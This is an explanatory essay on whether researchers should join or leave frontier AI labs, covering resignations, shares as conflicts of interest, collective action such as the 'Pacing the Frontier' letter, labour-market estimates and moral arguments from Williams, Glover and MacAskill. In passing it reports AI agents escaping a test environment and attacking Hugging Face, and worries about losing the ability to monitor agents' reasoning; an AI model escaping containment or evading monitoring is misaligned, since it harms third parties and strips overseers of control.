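In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He asked AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also said that before anyone builds much more capable systems, new science is needed to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring. That partly answers his criticism, but OpenAI was describing work already under way, not a concession to him.

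Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the end of August and explained why in late November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He asks his former colleagues to question their distrust of competitors, because any agreement to slow down will require labs to trust one another. He also wants Altman and Dario Amodei to spend more time talking, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. Anthropic has recently delayed its next large pretraining run and moved many capabilities researchers to safety, but the letter did not cause these changes, since Zarkesh already credits the company with them in it.

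Someone who turns down an offer can protest too. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He claims that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei benefits from this story, since it makes hiring for Anthropic sound like a public service, and he gives no figures. But Ruth would lose almost nothing by telling a lab why she is declining its offer. If several candidates give the same reason, the lab learns that it is losing potential staff over a particular policy, which it can't learn from a polite refusal.

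### If only the worried leave

Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, just when it most needs their complaints. Applied to AI labs, this is the composition argument. If the only researchers who quit are those who worry about safety, the lab slows down very little but loses its internal critics.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are worried, and 100 of the worried ones leave. If the lab replaces nobody, research output falls by about 3 per cent, assuming a labour share of 0.3, and the proportion of researchers who are worried falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If the lab fills every post and one newcomer in ten is worried, output recovers but the worried proportion remains 11 per cent.

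In 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, although the company had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for research like the Superalignment team's. Only three of them were still at the company by May 2024.

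But the argument is much weaker for one person. If one of the 200 worried researchers leaves, the group shrinks by half a per cent, which is more than the 0.03 per cent fall in research output but still too little for anyone to notice. The loss is larger if the researcher has authority over releases or leads a safety team. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on pretraining, so he probably gave up little influence there and gained a very large audience. Leaving was a much worse trade for Leike, who had a team and a promised share of the compute.

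The argument also assumes that worried employees restrain their employer. Marks said that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more worried, yet the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. If worried leaders haven't stopped their companies from building, one more worried engineer may not slow them much. The companies might have been more reckless under other leaders, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

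Zarkesh suggests that worry about safety can make a lab move faster. If employees believe their company is the most likely to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so. He believes this is how Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research to seeing faster progress as desirable. He credits the company with real sacrifices but thinks its good intentions didn't restrain it enough.

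### How far insiders can influence a lab

Staff sometimes influence their employers. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees at several labs signed a letter in July, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused training partly in response to growing concern among employees. The companies were also investigating what their models had done, so the pauses don't show how much the staff achieved on their own.

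Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure on AI companies has worked well for the modest effort people have put into it, because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains. For example, after strong public criticism of a draft federal law it had been privately promoting, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin still thinks the promised changes leave too little power to stop dangerous training. Coxon said, more cynically, that labs talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, employees have more power over what labs say than over what they do.

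Others have tried to change a lab's decisions from inside and failed. Before Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026, he gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition against Google's agreement with the Pentagon, and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. He left because he thought the agreement still lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says these commitments aren't binding.

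Researchers who speak up may also risk their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

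OpenAI denies this, saying that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the firings may make other employees hesitate to speak to outside evaluators. The researchers said they feared this had already happened, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

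A lab may also tolerate its critics because they make it look responsible. Hirschman describes American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the doubters would say, so their colleagues could ignore them and still feel they had heard both sides. Safety staff at a lab could end up in the same position, and their presence may also reassure customers and regulators.

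Working at a lab can also change a person's views. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at companies that already take the risks somewhat seriously, but some of its advisers warned that colleagues can shift a person's beliefs without any good argument. Zarkesh says he recognised how much of his reasoning had been motivated only after he left and spoke to hundreds of people outside. Someone who has just quit has a motive to believe that leaving was right, so his later view isn't free of bias either. His account still suggests that employees can't easily check their own judgement by asking colleagues.

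### Shares as a conflict of interest

An employee with shares may lose money if her lab acts cautiously. Suppose Ruth has the $4 million in stock from the earlier example, and her safety team finds a problem that would delay the next model by six months. If the delay would reduce the share price by 20 per cent, reporting the problem could cost her $800,000. She might report it anyway, but she would have a reason to hope her team's finding was wrong. Executives have far more stock and more say in the decision, so their conflict of interest is more serious.

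80,000 Hours describes people whose pay keeps them at a lab longer than they think they should stay. It adds that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a lab.

Joe Carlsmith accepted shares when he joined Anthropic, though he said he might give them up later. He wanted money to donate, fund his own projects and help his family. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose their value. Critics thought that someone who helps decide how a model should behave ought not to lose money by finding it unsafe. One reply is that friendships, status and salary also bias people, so refusing shares removes only one source of bias. Colleagues may also find a call for caution more persuasive from someone who would lose money along with them, although the public is more likely to trust someone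 with no stake.

A lab could reduce the conflict by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. Paying them less would push people who care about money towards capabilities work.

Coxon's case shows that the credibility of a person's criticism depends partly on which shares they hold. He left Anthropic two months before any of his stock there would have vested, and giving up that stock makes his warning more credible. He kept his shares in OpenAI, called them "blood money", and said he liked money. After widespread ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. The OpenAI shares do not explain his criticism of OpenAI, since he would lose money if people acted on it. They could have given him a reason to criticise Anthropic alone, but he criticised both companies.

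### The case for joining to do safety work

80,000 Hours does not recommend or reject the labs as a whole. It objects that most jobs there speed up AI development, even those in marketing and business, which do so by helping the company succeed. Among technical jobs, it suspects that building larger models speeds up development most, and that adapting finished models to particular uses does so less. The pretraining job Ruth has been offered is therefore close to the kind it warns against most strongly.

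It is much more favourable to jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risks. These include researching how to make models safe, writing the rules for when a lab may release one, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. A person can reduce risk in such a job even if the company as a whole increases it. Inside a lab she may also have better models, more compute and closer access to the people whose decisions she wants to improve.

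80,000 Hours advises people to treat influence over a lab's culture as a bonus, not a main reason to join. It says a worried employee might help act as the company's conscience by complaining internally, or resigning if necessary, but that in many cases this probably won't work and could backfire. On this view, the composition argument gives Ruth little reason to take the pretraining job, where her safety work would consist mainly of objecting.

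Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to a particular job in his account of his move to Anthropic in 2025. He joined even though he believes that advanced AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence yet.

He accepts that an employee normally strengthens whatever her organisation is doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. But he thinks the effects of a particular job can outweigh this. Labs can publish research on their most advanced models, demonstrate dangerous model behaviour and set standards for others, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He was wary of plans that depended on the company doing them even when they would severely damage its business.

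Carlsmith also took seriously an objection to his own role, helping to write Claude's specification. He thinks most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, and even a perfect document is useless if developers can't make a model follow it. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because it suited his training in philosophy and partly because he would learn how a lab works.

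He took some precautions. He had already published his views, so readers can compare them with what he says later. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could write about AI in general as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. If the job stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. These precautions make it easier to notice a change in his views, but not to tell whether evidence or social pressure caused it.

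### The case against

80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people reject any work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Many of them favour a pause. They can accept the whole argument about lost labour and still refuse the pretraining job, because they object to taking part. Strict opponents also object to safety jobs, which they think mainly improve the company's image.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles, according to the episode notes for 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. A contributor to *80 000 hours should remove openai from the job board* doubts that an insider could do much to improve OpenAI, given its structure and culture, but would make an exception for people who have an explicit plan for dealing with the company, can keep their own judgement, and can distinguish research that reduces risk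 from research that mostly helps the company.

Another argument is that people who want to restrain the labs should work from outside, because the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is very important, but replies that a pause is useful only if someone also works out how to make AI safe. He adds that people at labs can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

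### What each side would have to show

People who urge researchers to resign would need to show that resignations change decisions that matter for safety. Media coverage or a policy change soon after a resignation isn't enough. Better evidence would be a lab adopting a specific demand it had previously rejected, along with internal messages or testimony linking the decision to the resignation. Kokotajlo's case comes close, though the change was to the rules for departing employees. None of the 2026 resignations comes close yet. Quiet resignations are less likely to have an effect than public ones.

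To support their case, people who urge researchers to join labs need examples of safety staff changing a decision at real cost to the company, such as delaying a profitable model. They also need to show that the work would have been worse or later without the person who joined. Outsiders can't easily check this because labs keep most internal disputes secret, and successful objections may be the least visible. A lab could help by publishing how often its safety teams recommend delaying a release and how often it follows their advice.

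Before she accepts the safety job, Ruth could ask who has the power to stop a release, when the team last used that power, and whether she may publish results that embarrass the company. If the lab can't name a time it gave something up because of a safety objection, she should not count on changing its decisions, although her research might still be useful. She could also write down now what would make her leave, and give the list to a friend who doesn't work at a lab.

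## When many researchers act together

If Ruth threatens to resign over a policy, her lab can let her go and hire Daniel. It can't easily replace everyone if 50 of her colleagues make the same threat on the same day. Researchers who act together can therefore win concessions that they wouldn't win by resigning separately.

### Why joint departures do more damage

Replacement works best when few people leave. If only Ruth goes, the labs can usually find one newcomer like Tom. If 500 researchers leave in the same month, the labs won't find 500 people with the right experience, and raising pay won't produce them for a year or more. Poaching doesn't help if people leave every lab at once. In the labour-market formula used earlier, the supply elasticity is then close to zero, so the field loses almost a full researcher for each one who leaves.

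A joint departure can also remove a skill altogether. Suppose eight people at a lab know how to rescue a large training run that has failed. If one leaves, the other seven can cover for her, but if all eight leave, tens of thousands of chips may sit idle after the next serious fault until the lab finds someone to fix it. Losing eight people from eight different teams would do much less harm. The production function does not capture this difference because it treats labour as a single quantity. It does show that a mass departure hurts far more when compute is a poor substitute for people.

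A threat to resign can work without anyone leaving. Suppose a policy is worth $50 million a year to a lab, and each resignation would cost it $3 million. The lab would rather lose ten researchers than drop the policy. But if 20 threaten to resign, keeping the policy would cost $60 million, so the lab does better to drop it, and the 20 critics stay. The threat works only if managers believe it, and they may well doubt it when the people making it have millions of dollars in unvested shares.

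### Roy Bahat's case for staff power

In a Brookings essay, Roy Bahat argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than their chief executives. Losing staff can be fatal to an AI lab, he says, because so few people can extend what the best models do. He thinks a small number of committed employees can influence how a model develops. He also wants staff to seek formal power, such as an elected representative on the company's board or a works council through which employees advise executives.

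Bahat is a venture capitalist, so he can gain when researchers leave large labs to found start-ups, and he writes approvingly of people who do. He also argues that companies can move faster when they share power with their staff, which should appeal more to investors than to people who want AI to slow down.

He may still be right about scarcity, but he gives examples of staff winning without saying how often they lose. He also concedes that executives control the training budgets, that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

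Bahat's examples include resistance to military contracts and the revolt that brought back OpenAI's chief executive. The table compares a well-known case of each with the largest joint statement by lab employees in 2026.

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, November 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | End a Pentagon contract and never build technology for war | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | American support for tools to control the pace of AI |
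| Signatories | About 4,000, under 5% of staff | More than 700, over 90% of staff | About 1,300 at several companies, probably well under 14% of staff |
| Leverage | Bad publicity and about a dozen resignations | A threat to leave for jobs at Microsoft | The signatories' reputations, with no threat |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse and renounced weapons work until 2025 | Altman returned within five days | Voluntary steps by labs, and proposals for laws |

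### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's employees learned in early 2018 that the company was working on it, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

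The signatories won although more than 95 per cent of Google's staff hadn't signed. It helped that their demand would cost Google little. The contract was initially worth a reported $9 million, and Google could easily have lost more than that through resignations and failed recruitment. Google also gave them less than they wanted, since its principles still allowed other kinds of military work.

The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the best known of them, and in 2024 it won an Army contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Google might have built it sooner or better, but the protest mainly changed which company did the work. Google's staff had real power over their employer, but "someone else would do it" was still true of the company.

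Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 the company announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who had helped organise a protest against military work, stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and said that petitions hadn't been enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Protest had also become riskier after Google fired American employees in 2024 for protesting against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff who win a promise from their employer may have to keep up the pressure for as long as they want it kept.

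### OpenAI's staff and Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter telling the board to reinstate both men and resign. They said they might otherwise join the two at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

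No other group of AI researchers has shown so much power over a lab, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Nearly everyone signed, so the board could not hope to run the company with those who were left. The job offers made it easy to leave. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. They wanted their chief executive back, so they had his support and Microsoft's.

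Researchers who wanted their lab to slow down would have few of these advantages. No rich company is likely to offer 700 people their old salaries to stop building frontier models. The 2023 threat was also only to OpenAI. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued doing AI research after some weeks of disruption.

Staff power also does not always make a lab more cautious. OpenAI's board controlled the company through a non-profit and was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, the employees overruled the only body that could dismiss him.

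### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

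Published counts of the signatories range from 1,171 to 1,324, the figure software developer Simon Willison quotes. Even if all 1,324 had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have been only about 14 per cent of those companies' roughly 9,300 staff. The true share is lower because many worked at Google or Meta, but signatories may have made up a larger share of the two companies' researchers.

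The letter contains no threat to stop work and no call to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped it attract so many names, because people could sign if they wanted the ability to slow AI down but weren't sure it was time to do so. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Employees usually sign petitions to put pressure on their bosses, but many of the bosses signed this one, which was meant to put pressure on the US government.

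John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that the labs may need to coordinate. A worried researcher may suspect that her colleagues are worried too, without knowing whether they would support her in public. Now she can check whether their names are on the statement. That makes later joint action easier, even though the statement commits nobody to anything.

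Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that AI may need to slow down but that no lab can risk going first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would prefer that all of them slow down rather than all of them race, but each does better by racing, whatever its rivals choose. An enforceable rule or an agreement that outsiders can verify could change those incentives, but a letter does not.

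### What followed the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to slow AI development, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said on the day the letter appeared that companies might have to pace development. But he connected his remarks to an incident OpenAI had disclosed the week before, in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

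In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to the letter and took up its phrase. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI soon did the same. He also called for common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then for a global agreement. He wrote that he had been convinced by the speed at which AI was beginning to improve itself and by the attack on Hugging Face. He did not list pressure from his staff among his reasons.

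The White House and leading AI companies then signed a voluntary accord in which, according to Amodei, they advocated similar steps. The US government also began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a form of international cooperation, but it can't slow AI development.

In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, called for industry-wide limits that labs would exceed only if they could understand how their models behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Two days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI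 Reportedly Warn* reports that some insiders wanted training of new models to stop. That demand is much stronger than the one in the July letter, but the employees who made it were unnamed, so they had less leverage than a group that publicly refuses to work.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation. One is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, this could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, and promoted a bill he had written with Bernie Sanders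 to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Four months after the letter, the labs had taken some voluntary steps, but compulsory limits were still only proposals. The voluntary steps may also fall short of what the companies promised. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting fully employee-like access, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. The letter probably made it easier for executives to speak in favour of slowing down. Nobody can say how much of what followed was due to the letter, because a major security incident happened a week before it and Coxon resigned six weeks after it.

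### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* risked little, since their employers agreed with them. A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would require much more of researchers. Each would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. N and K have not been set. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety research.

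The pledge's condition addresses the fear of acting alone. Suppose 300 researchers at a lab would each stop work if 100 colleagues did the same, but none of them will go first, so all 300 carry on. Under the pledge, each can sign without risking protesting alone, because nobody has to act until enough others have signed. Until then, a website would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signers at each lab, without identifying the labs. Even a count below the threshold could impress governments more than an open letter, because the signers would have offered to give something up.

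The stoppage itself might not delay AI by much. If 100 average researchers at each of the seven labs stopped for six months, a field of 5,000 would lose 14 per cent of its labour. With a labour share of 0.3 and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output would fall by about 4.4 per cent, leaving the field roughly eight days behind. Unless the signatories were unusually important, most of the pledge's effect would have to come from publicity and bargaining.

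The proposal also faces serious practical obstacles. The website would have to check that people work at a lab without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Anyone who stopped work against orders could lose their job. A researcher on an H-1B visa could then have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Researchers in China might also attract their government's attention.

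The trigger requires N people at every lab to sign, so the staff of any one lab can block it by refusing. Leaving out the Chinese labs, or xAI, would make the target easier to reach but let those companies catch up while the others paused. Someone who replied to the proposal estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join. Even if the trigger is met, no one can make the signatories keep their word. Each might hope to keep her job while the others stop, though that would be embarrassing once her name was published.

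Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that researchers could organise under American labour law. They would not need a recognised union, because the law protects any two or more employees who act together over their working conditions. Working conditions could include safety-team staffing, whistleblower protection and the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees who went on strike over other safety questions would lose their protection against dismissal, but the essay argues that labs could hardly manage without dozens of their top researchers.

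Organised staff at two labs could also make a deal. If OpenAI's managers wanted to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and said Anthropic would otherwise do so first, OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's whether they would also refuse to build it. Competition law is stricter about agreements between companies than between unions, though the essay concedes that this example may be on the edge of what is legal. This is an advocate's account of the law, and it leaves out the important fact that the law does not protect supervisors, who probably include many of the researchers their labs would least like to lose.

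### How many people would have to leave to halve the pace

Coelho asked on a forum how many technical researchers would have to quit for frontier AI to progress half as fast over the next year. Respondents could choose the most important people but had to assume that the labs could hire replacements immediately. One respondent first estimated 25 to 1,000, with 75 per cent confidence, then raised the lower end to 100 after reading that about 50 senior staff had left OpenAI.

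This range is a guess by someone who claimed no relevant knowledge and admitted to being poorly calibrated. They started from about 25,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and supposed that a small elite does far more than its share of the work. The top 1 per cent would be 250 people. Losing the best 100 of them might then halve progress, even after the labs hired replacements.

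The production function can be used to test this. The table assumes a field of 5,000 researchers, a labour share of 0.3 and no replacement. The last column applies the 80/20 pattern described earlier, with the most productive people removed first.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of labour that must go to halve output | People, if all are equally productive | People, under the 80/20 pattern |
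|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2,500 | About 35 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 2,800 | About 80 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 4,200 | About 1,300 |
| 1 | 90% | 4,500 | About 2,400 |
| 2.58 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |

In the last row, output falls by only 44 per cent if everyone leaves. That can't be right for a lab with no researchers, at least until AI systems can run the experiments themselves. The formula is more reliable for small changes than for very large ones.

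The revised guess of 100 to 1,000 therefore holds only if productivity is extremely unequal and compute is a poor substitute for people, with σ below about 0.6. The researchers Forethought interviewed gave guesses that implied a σ between 0.7 and 1.2, which would put the number above 1,000 even under the 80/20 pattern. However, the formula ignores the damage from losing a whole team, so the true number could be lower if the people who left were the only ones with some essential skill.

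Hiring replacements helps the labs much less if productivity is very unequal. If 80 star researchers leave and the labs hire 80 average ones, the labs recover less than 2 per cent of the field's labour. If everyone is equally productive, replacing 2,800 departing researchers with equally good newcomers would make up the whole loss, although the labs couldn't find that many quickly. A relatively small walkout could therefore halve the pace of progress only if the most productive researchers took part, and many of them are founders, chief scientists and others with the most to lose if their lab falls behind.

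## Whether "someone else would do it" justifies taking the job

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins, and that the job would otherwise go to a young chemist with no scruples, who would probably push the research faster.

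The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). Applied to Ruth and the pretraining job, the older chemist's argument has three premises:

1. If Ruth declines, someone else will do the same work.
2. If someone else will do the same work, Ruth causes no additional harm by doing it.
3. If Ruth causes no additional harm by taking the job, she may take it.

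The claim that researchers are scarce is an objection to premise 1. If the field loses between a quarter and three-quarters of a researcher when Ruth withdraws, as estimated earlier, some of the work will not be done without her. Ruth can still say that she causes less harm than her job appears to, but she needs some benefit to set against the harm that is left.

If premise 1 is true, scarcity is no longer an issue and the argument depends on the other two premises. Philosophers have attacked both.

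### Williams on integrity

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. If George takes the job, his family is better off and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams says utilitarians must therefore find it obvious that George should accept, but Williams himself thinks this conclusion is wrong.

Williams objects in part that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what others do, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains. If George refuses the job and his rival speeds up the research, a utilitarian holds George as responsible for the result as if he had done the work himself. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions.

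Williams's main objection is about integrity, by which he means acting on the convictions a person has built a life around. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and finds that other people's interests outweigh it. If the rival had been lazy, the same calculation might have favored turning the job down, so George's career would depend on how hard a stranger works rather than on his own beliefs.

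A utilitarian could try to avoid this conclusion by counting the misery George would feel in the job. Williams replies that if taking the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational. He compares this guilt to the discomfort prejudiced people feel at the sight of a minority, which utilitarians would be embarrassed to count as a reason for removing the minority. He also doubts that George would set a bad example, because few people would notice what George did.

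Williams thinks other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his other example, soldiers will kill 20 prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other 19. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He gives no rule for when a conviction should give way, so his argument is hard to apply to Ruth. She fears that powerful AI could do great harm, but she hasn't built her life around opposing it. Someone who has campaigned against superintelligence for years is much more like George.

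### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that "someone else would do it" in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He points out that it would excuse almost anything, since somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. Few people take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thinks people who judge acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

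Glover first addresses the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so a week later each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a share of it.

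Ruth therefore can't excuse herself by saying that nobody would notice a delay of 24 minutes. But the principle gives no reason to reject premise 1, because if another bandit would have taken exactly the same beans, the villagers would have gone hungry anyway.

Glover's reply to that excuse relies on side effects, which count against premise 2. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, while rivals who don't care about the social value of their work may never do so. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. It also leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without hypocrisy. Someone who takes the job and deliberately works slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

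Ruth has a useful university job to stay in and could tell the lab why she is declining, so side effects give her a reason to refuse. But Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough. He describes a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, which is close to George's situation. Glover thinks such a person may be right to take the job.

Glover is not persuaded by the idea, which he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He objects that when we keep our own hands clean, other people usually bear the consequences. We can admire someone who couldn't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he made the wrong choice. Glover also denies that people must lose their integrity when they override a moral feeling. For example, someone revolted by experiments on animals may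 accept them after considering the medical benefits. This reply works well for first reactions, but it is less convincing for a conviction that has already survived years of reflection, as George's may have.

If everyone accepted Glover's reasoning, people might use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes Glover as answering that such a morality could be kept to the few people able to apply it properly, but a public adviser can't restrict its advice to those people. Besides making a moral point about doing harm oneself, 80,000 Hours suggests asking anyone who claims to be replaceable to explain why in detail. It thinks a confident claim of low impact needs an analysis like the one it made for doctors.

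### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

MacAskill argues that taking a controversial job is not only permissible for a replaceable person but often better than taking a harmless one, if the controversial job pays much more and the person donates the money. He excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, and answers two objections.

One objection to taking the job is that the worker harms people. In MacAskill's petrochemical example, Sophie would probably add no more carbon dioxide than her replacement. Since emissions affect everyone slightly, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill says that if the people at risk from climate change understood this, they would ask her to take it.

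In other jobs, the worker changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thinks it is still permissible for her to take the job if she does less harm overall than her replacement would and doesn't intend any of it. If she would do at least as much harm, she needs a much larger benefit to justify taking the job. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

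The risks from advanced AI, like those from climate change, fall on nearly everyone. But Ruth may not meet MacAskill's condition that she do no more harm than her replacement. George's rival would have pushed the research harder than George would, but Ruth is the lab's first choice, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do slightly more harm than Daniel. She could do poor work on purpose, but then she would be deceiving her colleagues every day, as in Glover's example.

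In response to the objection about integrity, MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but argues that most people choosing a career are not like him. Many have no deep commitment against the job, and some are still deciding what to believe. Others hold a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company, but if the salary would let her do more to limit climate change, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to reconsider. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

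But Engels's job did little to hold back communism, whereas Ruth's would directly advance the technology she fears. The comparison would be closer if she took a job at a bank to fund AI safety research.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog replies to MacAskill by quoting a man named Allen, who says he spent more than 30 years on Wall Street. Allen claims that everyone who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they earned to undo the harm they caused. Even if he is right about the industry, MacAskill's argument could still hold for one replaceable banker, because the harm would have happened without her.

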